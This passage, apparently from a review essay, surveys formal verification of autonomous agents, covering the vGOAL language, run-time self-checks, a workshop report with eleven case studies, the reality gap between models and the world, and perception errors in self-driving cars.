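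vGOAL, a language for programming autonomous agents, shows that one program can use both approaches. Its interpreter generates the agent's decisions, and engineers can also model check the program. The search can reveal situations in which correct reasoning leads to a bad decision, which is the kind of fault that worries Dennis. Both steps rely on the same description of the agent, however, so neither would object to a harm that the description leaves out.

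In work from 2024, logical agents check their own behaviour at run time. This could help if an agent acquires new rules after deployment, since the offline check did not cover them. But a self-check that relies on the agent's own beliefs would not detect a false belief about who owns a tower.

### Present practice

Farrell and colleagues describe how engineers use these methods. Their report is dated June 2026 but summarises a June 2024 workshop whose participants included Dennis and Fisher. It draws on expert discussion and eleven case studies rather than a survey of industry.

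They find that most deployed autonomous systems work only under substantial restrictions. The clearest successes are in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can limit what the system encounters. These restrictions are often sensible, but success under them doesn't show that a system would work without them. DAISY, for example, is a prototype that helps hospital staff assess emergency patients. It applies clinicians' rules to suggest possible diagnoses and tests, and a clinician makes the final decision. Its developers designed the reasoning so that people could examine and verify it, but they had not yet evaluated the system with real patients.

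The case studies use formal methods mostly for safety. Researchers model checked the decision rules of a household robot and helped users verify behaviours they had added themselves. Another team combined proof, run-time monitoring and physical tests for a robotic arm that grasps debris in space. Only one case study, a research programme on self-driving cars, lists morality among the properties it analyses. Farrell and colleagues say that social, legal and ethical requirements are often difficult to express in current modelling languages.

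In the debris project, some requirements also seemed satisfactory in simulation but ran into the limits of the physical hardware. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) calls the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world the reality gap. Simple models can still be useful. Luckcuck cites a study of a robot's field test in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of 33 bugs.

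Perception remains a particular problem because the seriousness of an error depends on the situation. Farrell and colleagues point out that mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign may matter far less than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign. A car may also recognise a person correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. For example, it may infer that a pedestrian is crossing the road when the person is in a picture on the side of a moving bus.

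Their roadmap puts shared benchmark cases, which Dennis also called for in the 2023 exchange, within the next ten years. It puts languages that can express contracts between components ten to twenty years away, and systems that verify themselves and broad acceptance by regulators more than twenty years away.
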